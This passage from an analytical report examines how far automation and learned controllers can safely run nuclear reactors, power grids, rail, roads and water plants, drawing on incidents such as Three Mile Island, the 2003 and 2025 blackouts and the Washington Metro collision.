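The estimate of four in a million is far too low if the channels share a weakness. With a beta factor of 0.05, shared causes alone would make the system fail 5 times in 10,000. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the channels correctly signalled a shutdown, but both breakers that should have cut the current stuck for the same reason. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. The breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment. In 1984 the NRC began requiring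 pressurised-water plants to have separate equipment, of a different design, that starts the emergency water supply and stops the turbine if the normal shutdown fails.

Identical programs contain the same errors, so designers of digital protection systems often add a backup that uses different technology, such as hard-wired electronics, and keep manual switches that don't depend on the software. Since 2023, the NRC has let applicants use a risk analysis to argue for less automatic backup.

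Everyday power control is slower than emergency shutdown. In a pressurised-water reactor, an automatic controller can move some of the control rods a step at a time to hold the water temperature steady, while operators adjust the boron dissolved in the water over hours. A boiling-water reactor changes power largely by pumping water through the core faster or slower. A poor controller may only wear out equipment, but it is dangerous if it can speed up the chain reaction too much.

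### Why a controller's power over the chain reaction needs a limit

Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from a steady state. At zero reactivity, each generation of neutrons is as large as the last, so the power stays constant. Pulling a control rod out adds reactivity, and the power rises.

People can control reactors because a few of the neutrons arrive late. In uranium fuel, about 0.65 per cent of them come from fragments of split atoms that decay seconds or minutes afterwards. As long as the added reactivity (ρ) is below this delayed fraction (β = 0.0065), the chain reaction can't grow without waiting for the late neutrons. The fragments decay at an average rate (λ) of about 0.08 per second, and the time the power takes to double is approximately:

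doubling time = 0.693 × (β − ρ) ÷ (λ × ρ)

For an added reactivity of 0.001, the power doubles about every 48 seconds (0.693 × 0.0055 ÷ 0.00008). Before this steady growth begins, the power jumps by a factor of β ÷ (β − ρ), where β is the delayed neutron fraction and ρ is the added reactivity.

| Added reactivity | Immediate jump in power | Power then doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 8 per cent | 104 seconds |
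| 0.001 | 18 per cent | 48 seconds |
| 0.003 | 86 per cent | 10 seconds |
| 0.005 | More than fourfold | 2.6 seconds |
| 0.0075 | Growth is fast from the start | 0.07 seconds |

The last row needs a different formula, because above 0.0065 the chain reaction no longer depends on the late neutrons. The row assumes each generation takes 0.0001 seconds, but generations are shorter in many power reactors. The table also leaves out the effect of heat. In most designs, hotter fuel reduces reactivity and slows the rise, but a large enough surge can destroy the fuel first.

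A surge of this kind killed three men at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, in January 1961. Investigators concluded that one of them had lifted the central control rod by about 50 centimetres, when the job required about 10.

The same arithmetic can be used to limit how much reactivity a learned controller may add. Suppose a reactor is running at 80 per cent power and its protection system acts at 110 per cent. If the controller can add at most 0.001, its worst command raises the power to about 95 per cent at once and to 110 per cent about ten seconds later. An operator would be unlikely to diagnose the fault in that time, but a protection system that responds within a second or two is fast enough. If the controller could suddenly add 0.005, the power would be far above the limit before the rods began to fall.

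The limit has to cover the total reactivity added as well as each rod movement, because ten small withdrawals can add up to one large one. Boeing made this mistake with MCAS, which limited each movement of the stabilizer but not the total. It is safest to give the controller a rod that adds no more than 0.001 in reactivity even when fully withdrawn, because no software fault can then remove the limit.

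### Heat after shutdown

Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction, but the fission products already in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is 6 or 7 per cent of full power. It falls to a little over 1 per cent after an hour and about half a per cent after a day. At that level, a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces 15 megawatts, enough to boil away 24 tonnes of water an hour. A protection system therefore also has to start the cooling, which must last for days.

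At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded the emergency generators, and three cores melted. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, point out that people had decided the height of the sea wall and the position of the generators before construction began. They argue that today's decisions about where to use AI in reactors could contribute to a future accident in the same way.

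### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the most serious at an American commercial nuclear plant, became serious because people overruled equipment that was working. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours.

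According to the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Two and a half minutes later, an operator switched off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and the operators had learned never to let it fill completely. But the core was losing water, and no instrument showed the level there. The relief valve was stuck open, but a light on the panel suggested it was shut because the light showed only that the closing signal had been sent. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

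The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This is strong evidence for automating emergency cooling, but weaker evidence for automation in general. The pumps followed a fixed rule about low pressure, whereas a learned controller that relied on the pressuriser's level might have reduced the flow as the operators did. People also stopped the leak, after a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the valve and the crew closed a second one behind it.

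Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977, at low power and without damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned in an internal memo that the core could lose its cover of water if this happened at full power, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

Within weeks of the accident, the NRC told operators of this type of plant to keep emergency injection running until specified readings showed that the reactor water was well below boiling point. Setting conditions for an override is better than forbidding overrides, because emergency systems sometimes start when they aren't needed.

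### Networks and updates

The next three incidents began in ordinary computers and networks, outside the protection systems.

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm entered the network at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It disabled the display of safety readings for almost five hours and the plant's process computer for just over six, according to the information notice the NRC sent to other plants. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and the operators still had conventional instruments.

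On 19 August 2006, Reactor 3 at Browns Ferry in Alabama was running when it lost both of the pumps that recirculate water through its core. The controllers for the pump motors had stopped responding because of excessive traffic on the plant's network. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. In a 2007 notice, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that the plant's owner could not establish whether another controller on the network had caused the traffic or had failed because of it.

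On 7 March 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia installed an update on an office computer that collected chemical data from the plant. When the computer restarted, it reset data in the control system. The safety systems treated the missing values as a fall in cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours. The Washington Post reported this in June 2008, based on the account filed with the NRC.

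None of the three incidents supports giving more functions to networked software. Hatch does support simple automatic protection, which stopped the reactor when its readings were no longer reliable. Browns Ferry supports keeping operators, because they recognised the problem and acted correctly. Davis-Besse supports keeping instruments that don't use the network. The incidents also show why a dependency map has to include office computers and contractors' connections, even though few people would think of them as reactor equipment.

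### What AI does at today's plants

American nuclear plants now use AI widely, but mainly for paperwork. By October 2026, AI tools were available at almost all of the country's 94 operating reactors and in use at most of them, according to an IEEE Spectrum article summarised in *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. One widely available tool is NIVA, an assistant that Atomic Canyon tested at plants run by Constellation Energy and offered to the whole fleet in August. A competitor, Nuclearn, reports working with more than 65 American companies.

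The assistant NIVA answers plain-language questions from regulations, industry standards and technical reports, and a second assistant covers operating experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Atomic Canyon used 53 million pages of public NRC documents to teach its model the industry's terms and rules. Such tools could help plants with the extensive work of documenting incidents and proving they comply with the rules, as many experienced staff are leaving. Trey Lauderdale, the company's founder, said in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the industry could not reach its goals without generative AI. Lauderdale has a product to sell, but he still expects people to keep making the decisions about running reactors for the foreseeable future.

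These tools fall on the advisory side of the nuclear regulators' four-region model, and an engineer usually has time to check the answer against the original document. The risk is that fewer engineers will do so, or be able to. Verma and Williams warn that AI could erode the skills of operators, regulators and researchers. They also warn that much of its use in nuclear work goes undocumented, and they want people to declare when they use it.

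### The PUR-1 experiment

In July 2026 researchers announced that they had let machine-learning software in Idaho adjust the power of PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes two stages. First, an ordinary digital control loop sent commands to an auxiliary control rod. The team then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score best. The system linked supercomputers in Idaho, a Microsoft cloud centre in Virginia and the reactor. It held the power steady by correcting small fluctuations, and nobody at the site moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety system could override the software throughout.

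The laboratory calls this a first, while Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, limits the claim to the United States. The experiment shows that a learned controller can work with real sensors, a real rod and a link across several states. Like the system the water utility plans, it had protection that the controller could not overrule.

But PUR-1 is a very easy reactor to control safely. It produces enough power for about ten microwave ovens, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*, which suggests roughly 10 kilowatts. A large power reactor makes about 300,000 times as much heat. PUR-1's decay heat just after shutdown would be at most about 650 watts, so the experiment provides no evidence about cooling. Its core also barely warms up, whereas a power reactor's controller has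 to handle reactivity that changes as the fuel heats, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons and builds up for hours after the power drops.

The announcement doesn't state the running time or the number of faults, so we can't estimate a failure rate from it. By the 3/n rule, even ten hours without a fault would show only that the controller fails no more than about once every three hours.

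The distance between the controller and the reactor also matters more when the control rod can add more reactivity. If the controller has added 0.001 too much reactivity and its correction arrives a second late, the power grows by an extra 1.5 per cent. If it has added 0.005 too much, the power grows by about 30 per cent. A remote link is therefore acceptable only if the rod can't add much reactivity and if it holds still or moves into the core when the link fails.

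A separate project at PUR-1 puts more checks inside the controller. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describes software that uses fixed rules to narrow the possible actions, predicts what each would do, and scores the results. It rules out any action that would violate a safety constraint. This resembles the Simplex monitor, except that the prediction comes from a learned model and may be wrong in conditions its training data didn't cover. Reactors that run well produce very little data on abnormal conditions, and Chatzidakis notes that this shortage can limit how well such models perform.

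The practical aim is to run several small reactors from one distant control room, which Purdue University expects to reduce operating and maintenance costs. Not counting cover for leave and training, ten plants with two operators each on duty at all times would need about 84 full-time staff, while one control room with four on duty would need about 17. But if a fault in the shared network disturbed all ten reactors at once, those four operators would have to deal with all of them.

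### Prometheus and ADANES

American officials at first described much bolder plans. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that in December 2025 Rian Bahran of the Department of Energy presented a future of closely linked AI and nuclear power at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium. One slide gave an estimate of less than 5 per cent human intervention in normal operation. Heidy Khlaaf, co-author of *Fission for Algorithms*, told 404 Media that this was a more dangerous use of AI than officials had previously advertised. The estimate also leaves out abnormal operation, when operators matter most.

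A month later, the director of Idaho National Laboratory told Congress about Prometheus, a reactor that AI would design, analyse, manufacture and operate "with minimal human intervention", according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*.

The project's stated aims for reactor operation have since become more modest. In July 2026 the project won $60 million over three years, subject to funding by Congress. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) describes work with a human in the loop. The project's page, Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus*, now uses "autonomous operations" for software that monitors a plant, detects anomalies and recommends actions under human oversight. By that description, the software would not be an automated decision system. The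 page also calls it "super intelligence", the US administration's name for all AI since September 2026. The first production version is due by March 2027.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' ADANES is a reactor design whose core cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, so a particle accelerator supplies extra neutrons. In July 2026 its developers presented a plan for adding AI. *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (Institute of Modern Physics, 2026) outlines the plan's five layers: shared data, models based on physics, control of physical equipment, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". The developers hope that combining data with physics and expert knowledge will make opaque AI acceptable in a nuclear plant. They have not yet finished building CiADS, the facility meant to test the reactor design.

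An accelerator-driven subcritical reactor reduces the danger of a bad command. Suppose every 100 neutrons lead to only 97 in the next generation. An extra 0.001 of reactivity would then raise the power by about 3 per cent and no further, whereas in an ordinary reactor the power would keep doubling. Switching off the accelerator also ends the chain reaction, though the reactor still needs cooling to remove decay heat. But a controller that sets the strength of the beam can double the power by doubling the beam, so the beam needs its own fixed limit. Safety evidence for the fifth layer is hard to gather because its software keeps changing and never builds up a test record.

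### Part 53: plants that need no operator action

Part 53, a rule the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued on 25 March 2026, allows reactors that can limit an accident without relying on operators. The rule doesn't require AI, and such a plant may rely on physics instead, such as air that carries heat away without pumps. It took effect that spring, and developers can choose it instead of the older rules, which the NRC wrote mainly for water-cooled reactors.

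Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes a new category of plant, the self-reliant-mitigation facility. The designer must show that the plant meets the safety criteria without relying on any human action to limit an accident. The plant can then employ generally licensed operators, whom the NRC doesn't license individually. The rule is also more flexible about how many staff a plant needs and where they work, which makes remote operation possible.

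Three Mile Island is part of the case for the rule, since operators' mistakes are less dangerous at a plant that needs no human action to stay safe. Small reactors make that goal realistic. One day after shutdown, a reactor that makes 10 megawatts of heat gives off only about 50 kilowatts, roughly the output of two household boilers, and a well-designed vessel can release that much heat to the surrounding air. NRC officials quoted in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) expect to approve designs in 18 months or less and to cut the cost of an application by half or more. An earlier NRC analysis estimated that industry and the regulator would together save $54 million to $68 million on a single applicant.

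The draft received 915 comments in 152 submissions (NRC, 2026). Some critics considered early versions too rigid to use, but there are also good reasons to worry that the final rule is too loose.

The claim that a plant needs nobody on site depends on an analysis of possible accidents, and analysts can overlook some. Operators sometimes rescue a plant from a fault nobody predicted, but staff hundreds of miles away can't go and look at a valve. New designs have no operating record to test the analysis against. Perkins Coie adds that the first applicants will have no precedents to follow, and that guidance on subjects including maintenance, inspection and security was still unfinished when the rule came out.

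Part 53 also relaxes several protections at once. Developers may propose sites in more densely populated areas if the benefits outweigh the added risk, plants may rely on armed responders from outside, and the NRC no longer requires a separate study of aircraft impacts. The NRC argues that the required risk analysis covers extreme events well enough. But if the same analysis also justifies fewer operators and a site nearer to a town, one mistake in it weakens all of these protections, which defence in depth is meant to prevent.

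The rule is therefore easiest to defend for very small reactors, where the owner can test the main claim directly. Before routine operation starts, the owner could shut the reactor down from full power, cut the outside electricity and the link to the control room, and leave the plant untouched for several days. If temperatures settle at a safe level, the plant has passed a test that no large reactor of an older design could pass. The test would not cover a controller that adds too much reactivity while the plant is running, so the limits on rods remain necessary.

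### Can the existing rules handle AI?

Part 53 does not explain how to license a learned controller. In June 2023, the NRC began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 guides. It concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI but needed clarification in some areas. The Southwest Research Institute did the underlying analysis.

Nuclear Engineering International describes the eight kinds of gap that the institute found in 71 guides. The largest group of guides assumes that people carry out routine tests and monitoring. Others explain how to keep control room air breathable. That would matter less if nobody worked there, though the equipment would still need protection. The analysis also leaves open whether operators should train for tasks that AI has taken over, and whether they need a switch to take back control. Experience with automation suggests that they need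 both the training and the switch, at least where the safety case depends on people taking over.

Few regulations would forbid AI outright, because most specify what must happen rather than who must do it. The main exceptions require physics-based models for emergency core cooling and for calculating how easily metal fractures. The institute suggested writing new guides on AI instead of amending dozens of old ones. It also recommended that AI systems detect inputs unlike their training data, flag abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading.

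"Generally sufficient" means that the rules leave room for AI, but the NRC then knew of no way to estimate a learned controller's failure rate, so the phrase doesn't imply that anyone knows how to prove one safe. The NRC's later work with France and Germany concerns AI that helps regulators read documents, for instance by classifying plant incident reports. Its November 2026 account of its preparations lists no guide for AI that controls a reactor. A developer who wants learned software to move control rods would have to base the safety case on a weak rod and a separate protection system, the arrangement the PUR-1 team used in its experiment.

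## City power, water, roads and rail

City systems depend on each other and are spread over hundreds of sites and several owners, whereas a reactor's protection system guards one machine on one site. A power cut can shut off traffic signals and stop trains and water pumps within the same minute, so anyone assessing automation in one system has to consider the others too.

### What is automated already

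Most control in these systems is already automatic, and nearly all of it follows fixed rules.

| | Protection | Routine control | Where learned software comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power** | Relays disconnect faulty lines and generators within a fraction of a second | Control centres adjust generators every few seconds and recalculate the schedule every few minutes | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine that feed the schedule |
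| **Roads** | A separate device blocks green lights in conflicting directions | Signals follow fixed timings or respond to detectors | Proposing or setting the length of each green |
| **Water** | Float switches stop a tank overflowing, and cut-offs stop dosing pumps | Local controllers start pumps when a tank runs low | Scheduling pumps for hours when electricity is cheap |
| **Rail** | Equipment brakes a train that is too fast or too close to another | On many metros, software drives the train between stations | Planning timetables and predicting which parts will fail |

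Learned software mostly works in the slower layers of control, where a mistake usually costs money before it endangers anyone. If a wind forecast is too high, the grid operator must use reserve generators, and customers lose power only if the error is larger than the reserve. In water systems, a full tank gives staff hours to notice a pump scheduling problem. But software that delays pumping until electricity is cheap may leave too little water for a fire or a power cut, so the utility should set a minimum tank level that the software can't change.

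Developers measured most of the published benefits themselves, and some chose comparisons that made the benefits look larger. Google reported in 2019 that machine-learning forecasts had raised the value of its wind power by about 20 per cent, compared with making no delivery commitments to the grid. The figure therefore doesn't show how much better the forecasts were than conventional ones. Google also says that its Green Light project, which suggests traffic-signal timings to city engineers, could reduce stops by up to 30 per cent.

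In a 2012 trial in Pittsburgh, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed their own traffic signal system, Surtrac, at nine junctions and measured travel times about 25 per cent shorter than with the old timings. Surtrac used detectors and conventional scheduling methods, without a learned model. A city that wants learned signal control should therefore require it to outperform both a system like Surtrac and the old fixed timings.

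### The North American blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio spread across eight American states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

At about 14:14 on August 14, 2003, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without warning the operators. According to BTW Media's summary of the task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05. Then a high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected, and others followed. About an hour later, the failures became an uncontrollable cascade.

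When the main alarm server failed at 14:41, the backup computer took over all its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. As at NATS, the backup protected against broken hardware but not against a software fault.

The operators did receive some warnings. A spokeswoman for the regional grid coordinator described at least three conversations with FirstEnergy while the trouble was growing (Shepard, 2003, *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*). But the operators' own screens showed no alarms, and they did not act in time. Later simulations suggested that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have stopped the cascade. That is about 2 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts in the area the blackout eventually reached.

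*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the body that sets grid reliability standards in North America, attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, including those responsible for keeping trees away from the lines. The alarm program was therefore not solely to blame. Its failure mattered because it took away the operators' chance to correct those earlier mistakes.

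A simple check could have given the operators that chance. If the alarm program had sent a test signal every minute, and a separate device had sounded a buzzer after two missed signals in a row, they would have known about the failure by about 14:16, nearly 50 minutes before the first of these lines disconnected.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds, leaving operators in Spain little time to respond. More than 50 million people lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

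Generators help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Long lines that carry little current produce reactive power and so raise the voltage. Most wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, even if the voltage was already too high.

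Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillated twice. Operators calmed them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 | The voltage began to rise quickly. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, removing 355 megawatts of generation. |
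| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several regions began disconnecting, removing a further 928 megawatts. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected. |

Each plant disconnected to protect its equipment, but it then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

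A cascade like this can happen even when every sensor and relay works correctly. Suppose ten power stations are set to disconnect at 435, 436, 437 kilovolts and so on up to 444, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kilovolts. If the voltage reaches 435, one station disconnects and the voltage rises to 437. Two more then disconnect, raising it to 441. Four more disconnect, raising it to 449, and then the last three disconnect. If each disconnection added only half a kilovolt, the cascade would stop after one station.

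Spain's rules left almost no room between normal operation and disconnection. They allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods but required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage, so a plant could follow the rules and still disconnect while the grid was within its permitted range. Analysts use STPA to find this kind of accident, in which disconnecting is reasonable for each plant but disastrous for the whole grid.

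In the actual blackout, however, ENTSO-E found that many protection settings differed from the requirements. Some plants disconnected at too low a voltage or without the delay that would have let a brief surge pass. Several large conventional generators also gave less voltage support than they should have. The panel found no single root cause.

The automatic emergency plans worked as designed, but they were designed to disconnect customers when there is too little generation, which was not the problem here. Disconnecting customers reduces the current in the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

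Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have helped. Operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends connecting them automatically, which a fixed rule can do. It also wants grid operators to check the cause whenever a generator disconnects unexpectedly on an ordinary day, so that they can find a wrong setting before it contributes to a blackout.

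Before the Iberian blackout, Spain's grid operator had noticed that renewable plants gave too little voltage support and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) by UKERC, a British energy research centre. The plants could have supported the voltage if they had been required to, and UKERC rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable power.

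The Ohio operators had an hour to act but didn't know what was happening. The Spanish operators could see the voltage rising, but they had 78 seconds before the grid lost more than 2,500 megawatts of generation. Better displays would have helped in Ohio, but only faster automatic equipment or wider safety margins could have helped in Spain.

### The Washington Metro collision of 2009

Railways have used automatic protection for more than a century, and much of it depends on detecting where the trains are. A track circuit detects a train by sending an electrical signal through a stretch of rail. The train's wheels and axles short-circuit the signal, so it doesn't reach the receiver, and the system treats that stretch as occupied. A broken wire or a power cut has the same effect, so most faults stop the trains, which is inconvenient but safe.

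On 22 June 2009 one Metro train ran into the back of another near Fort Totten station in Washington, D.C., killing nine people. Railway Age's *Metrorail signal failure prompts NTSB safety recommendations* explains that a stray signal from the track circuit's transmitter reached the receiver by a path that bypassed the rails. It looked like a valid signal, so the system treated the track as empty while a train was standing on it.

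The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reports that the control system kept sending speed commands to the approaching train until the moment of impact. The operator in that train's cab was among those killed. Like the operators in Ohio, she had no warning from the system she was supervising.

Metro developed a test that would have found the fault after two trains nearly collided at Rosslyn, Virginia, in 2005, but did not use it throughout the network, according to the NRC's *June 2009 Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2011). The NRC, which regulates nuclear power, wrote up the accident as a lesson in safety culture for the nuclear industry.

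A train can't leave one stretch of track without entering the next, so a small independent program could also have caught the fault by following each train along the line and stopping traffic behind any that disappeared. Metro instead returned to manual driving after the accident and didn't bring back automatic driving until December 2024. Manual driving gave the operators more to do, but the signals still relied on track circuits.

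### Why driverless metros work

Other cities had been running driverless trains for decades. Kobe opened its Port Island line in 1981, followed by Lille in 1983 and Vancouver in the mid-1980s. According to UITP, the international public transport association, the world had more than 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro by 2018.

The safety of automated trains depends mainly on three features that don't use machine learning. The track is closed to other traffic, so the software doesn't have to predict whether a cyclist will turn. Many stations also have platform doors that keep passengers off the rails. If something goes wrong, the train can stop and stay where it is, although passengers stuck in a tunnel will eventually need rescuing.

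A protection layer, separate from the software that drives the train, decides when to brake. Its calculation is short. A train at 80 kilometres an hour covers 22 metres a second. If the brakes take two seconds to respond and then slow the train by 1 metre per second each second, it needs:

22 × 2 + 22² ÷ (2 × 1) = 286 metres

When the clear track ahead is only slightly longer than the train's stopping distance, the protection layer applies the brakes, regardless of the driving software's commands. Engineers can verify a rule this simple, but it works only if the clear track is measured accurately, as the Washington collision showed.

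In June 2019, a driverless metro train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A wire carrying the direction command had broken, and the motors kept their previous setting. The designers could have made the train stop when the signal was lost, just as the water utility's dosing pump stops when its wire breaks.

In May 2021, a driverless train full of passengers collided with an empty one in Kuala Lumpur, injuring more than 200 people. A staff member was driving the empty train manually after a fault. Manual operation is a necessary backup, but the automatic protection may not cover it, so rail operators should decide in advance how to keep other trains away from a manually driven train.

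### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Stopping is less safe for driverless cars than for trains on a closed track, because a stationary car can block an ambulance. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes.

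The cars were already programmed to treat junctions with dark traffic signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

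Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A car that loses its connection can't contact a person for help. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections, but either problem leaves a car waiting for a response.

Remote human help is sensible when one self-driving car meets a situation it can't handle, but it scales badly when one event affects the whole fleet. Suppose 500 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. One person can just about handle the resulting 50 requests an hour. If a power cut makes every car request help once every half hour, the company gets 1,000 requests an hour and needs 17 people to answer them. Before approving such a service, a city should ask how many requests an hour the company can answer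 when all the traffic signals fail, and what each car does if it gets no answer within 30 seconds.

Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and later returned them to depots in stages. It has since begun giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog of confirmation requests, but it also removes a human check in difficult conditions. Waymo doesn't say how many cars stalled or how many requests prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't judge whether the change makes the cars safer.

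The Iberian blackout disrupted trains, traffic signals and telecommunications across much of the peninsula. It also cut off voice communication at local grid companies and power stations, which slowed efforts to restore power. Power Magazine reports that the panel wants grid operators and important generators to have at least 24 hours of communication that doesn't rely on public networks. A city's dependency map should show which emergency plans depend on working phones.

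### What water plants have to show before running unattended

Water treatment plants have adjusted chemical doses automatically for decades, usually in proportion to the flow. Deciding when a plant may run unattended is harder. Ten American states and Ontario publish joint waterworks standards that set conditions for this at plants treating river or lake water. The main conditions address problems much like those in other systems.

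| Condition | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Every major alarm shuts the plant down, and only a person may restart it | A controller that repeats its mistake |
| The control system can test its own alarms | An alarm that fails silently, as in Ohio |
| Staff can run every treatment function by hand | Loss of the control system |
| A qualified operator is always on call nearby and inspects the plant every day | Faults that the sensors miss |
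| The plant proves itself for at least six months with an operator on duty | Faults that appear only in some seasons |
| Stored water covers demand during a shutdown | A safe shutdown that leaves the city dry |

These conditions are designed for conventional automation. A utility with a learned dosing controller should meet them all and add the protection needed in the water example, because six months without trouble provides little evidence about an event that should happen once in 10,000 years.

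The standards also recommend feeding liquid chemicals from a small tank that holds no more than about 30 hours' supply, so a runaway pump can't empty the main store into the water. The tank limits only the total amount released, so the pump's maximum rate needs a limit too. A pump that emptied a full 30-hour tank in three hours would deliver ten times the normal dose.

Physical limits protect against dangerous commands whatever their cause. In February 2021, the sodium hydroxide setting at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and an operator quickly reversed it. Officials first blamed a hacker, but the FBI later said it could not confirm an intrusion, and a former city manager thought an employee had made a mistake. A pump too small to deliver that dose would have protected customers in either case.

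### Attacks on infrastructure

In July 2026, attackers disrupted control equipment at more than 30 Minnesota water systems within two days, a large test of manual operation. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) describes the effects in four towns. Braham's treatment plant stopped, and the town asked residents to use less water until it restarted. Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations but ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also maintained service.

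Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* says that most affected utilities switched to manual control and that the water stayed safe. Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) says Minnesota counted a system as affected if investigators confirmed malicious activity there, even if the water kept flowing.

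Officials have not said who was responsible, and they reported no use of AI in the Minnesota attacks. But warnings about AI-assisted attacks multiplied over the following months:

- In August, CISA and other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to prepare attacks on industrial controllers, with water and energy among the main targets.
- On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.
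- On 30 November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.
- On 5 December, the FBI said that such campaigns had been targeting several infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, describes break-ins and stolen data but no physical damage.

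The British and American agencies agree that these tools exploit familiar weaknesses and mainly make attacks faster and more numerous. Known defences therefore still work, and the agencies recommend keeping equipment off the internet where possible, installing security updates promptly and dividing networks into separate parts. But small utilities have less time to set up these defences. A town's waterworks may once have escaped attention because breaking in wasn't worth a skilled person's time, but automated tools greatly weaken that protection.

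Some attackers target the safety equipment itself. In a separate campaign that US agencies described in July, attackers altered the readings that operators saw and disabled automatic shutdowns and alarms. Attackers could not remotely disable the water utility's chlorine cut-off, because it has no network connection, and falsified screen readings would not affect the operators' tests of the storage tank.

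### What central control changes

The Minnesota attackers had to disrupt each utility's equipment separately. If one central system had controlled all 30 plants, a single break-in could have reached them all.

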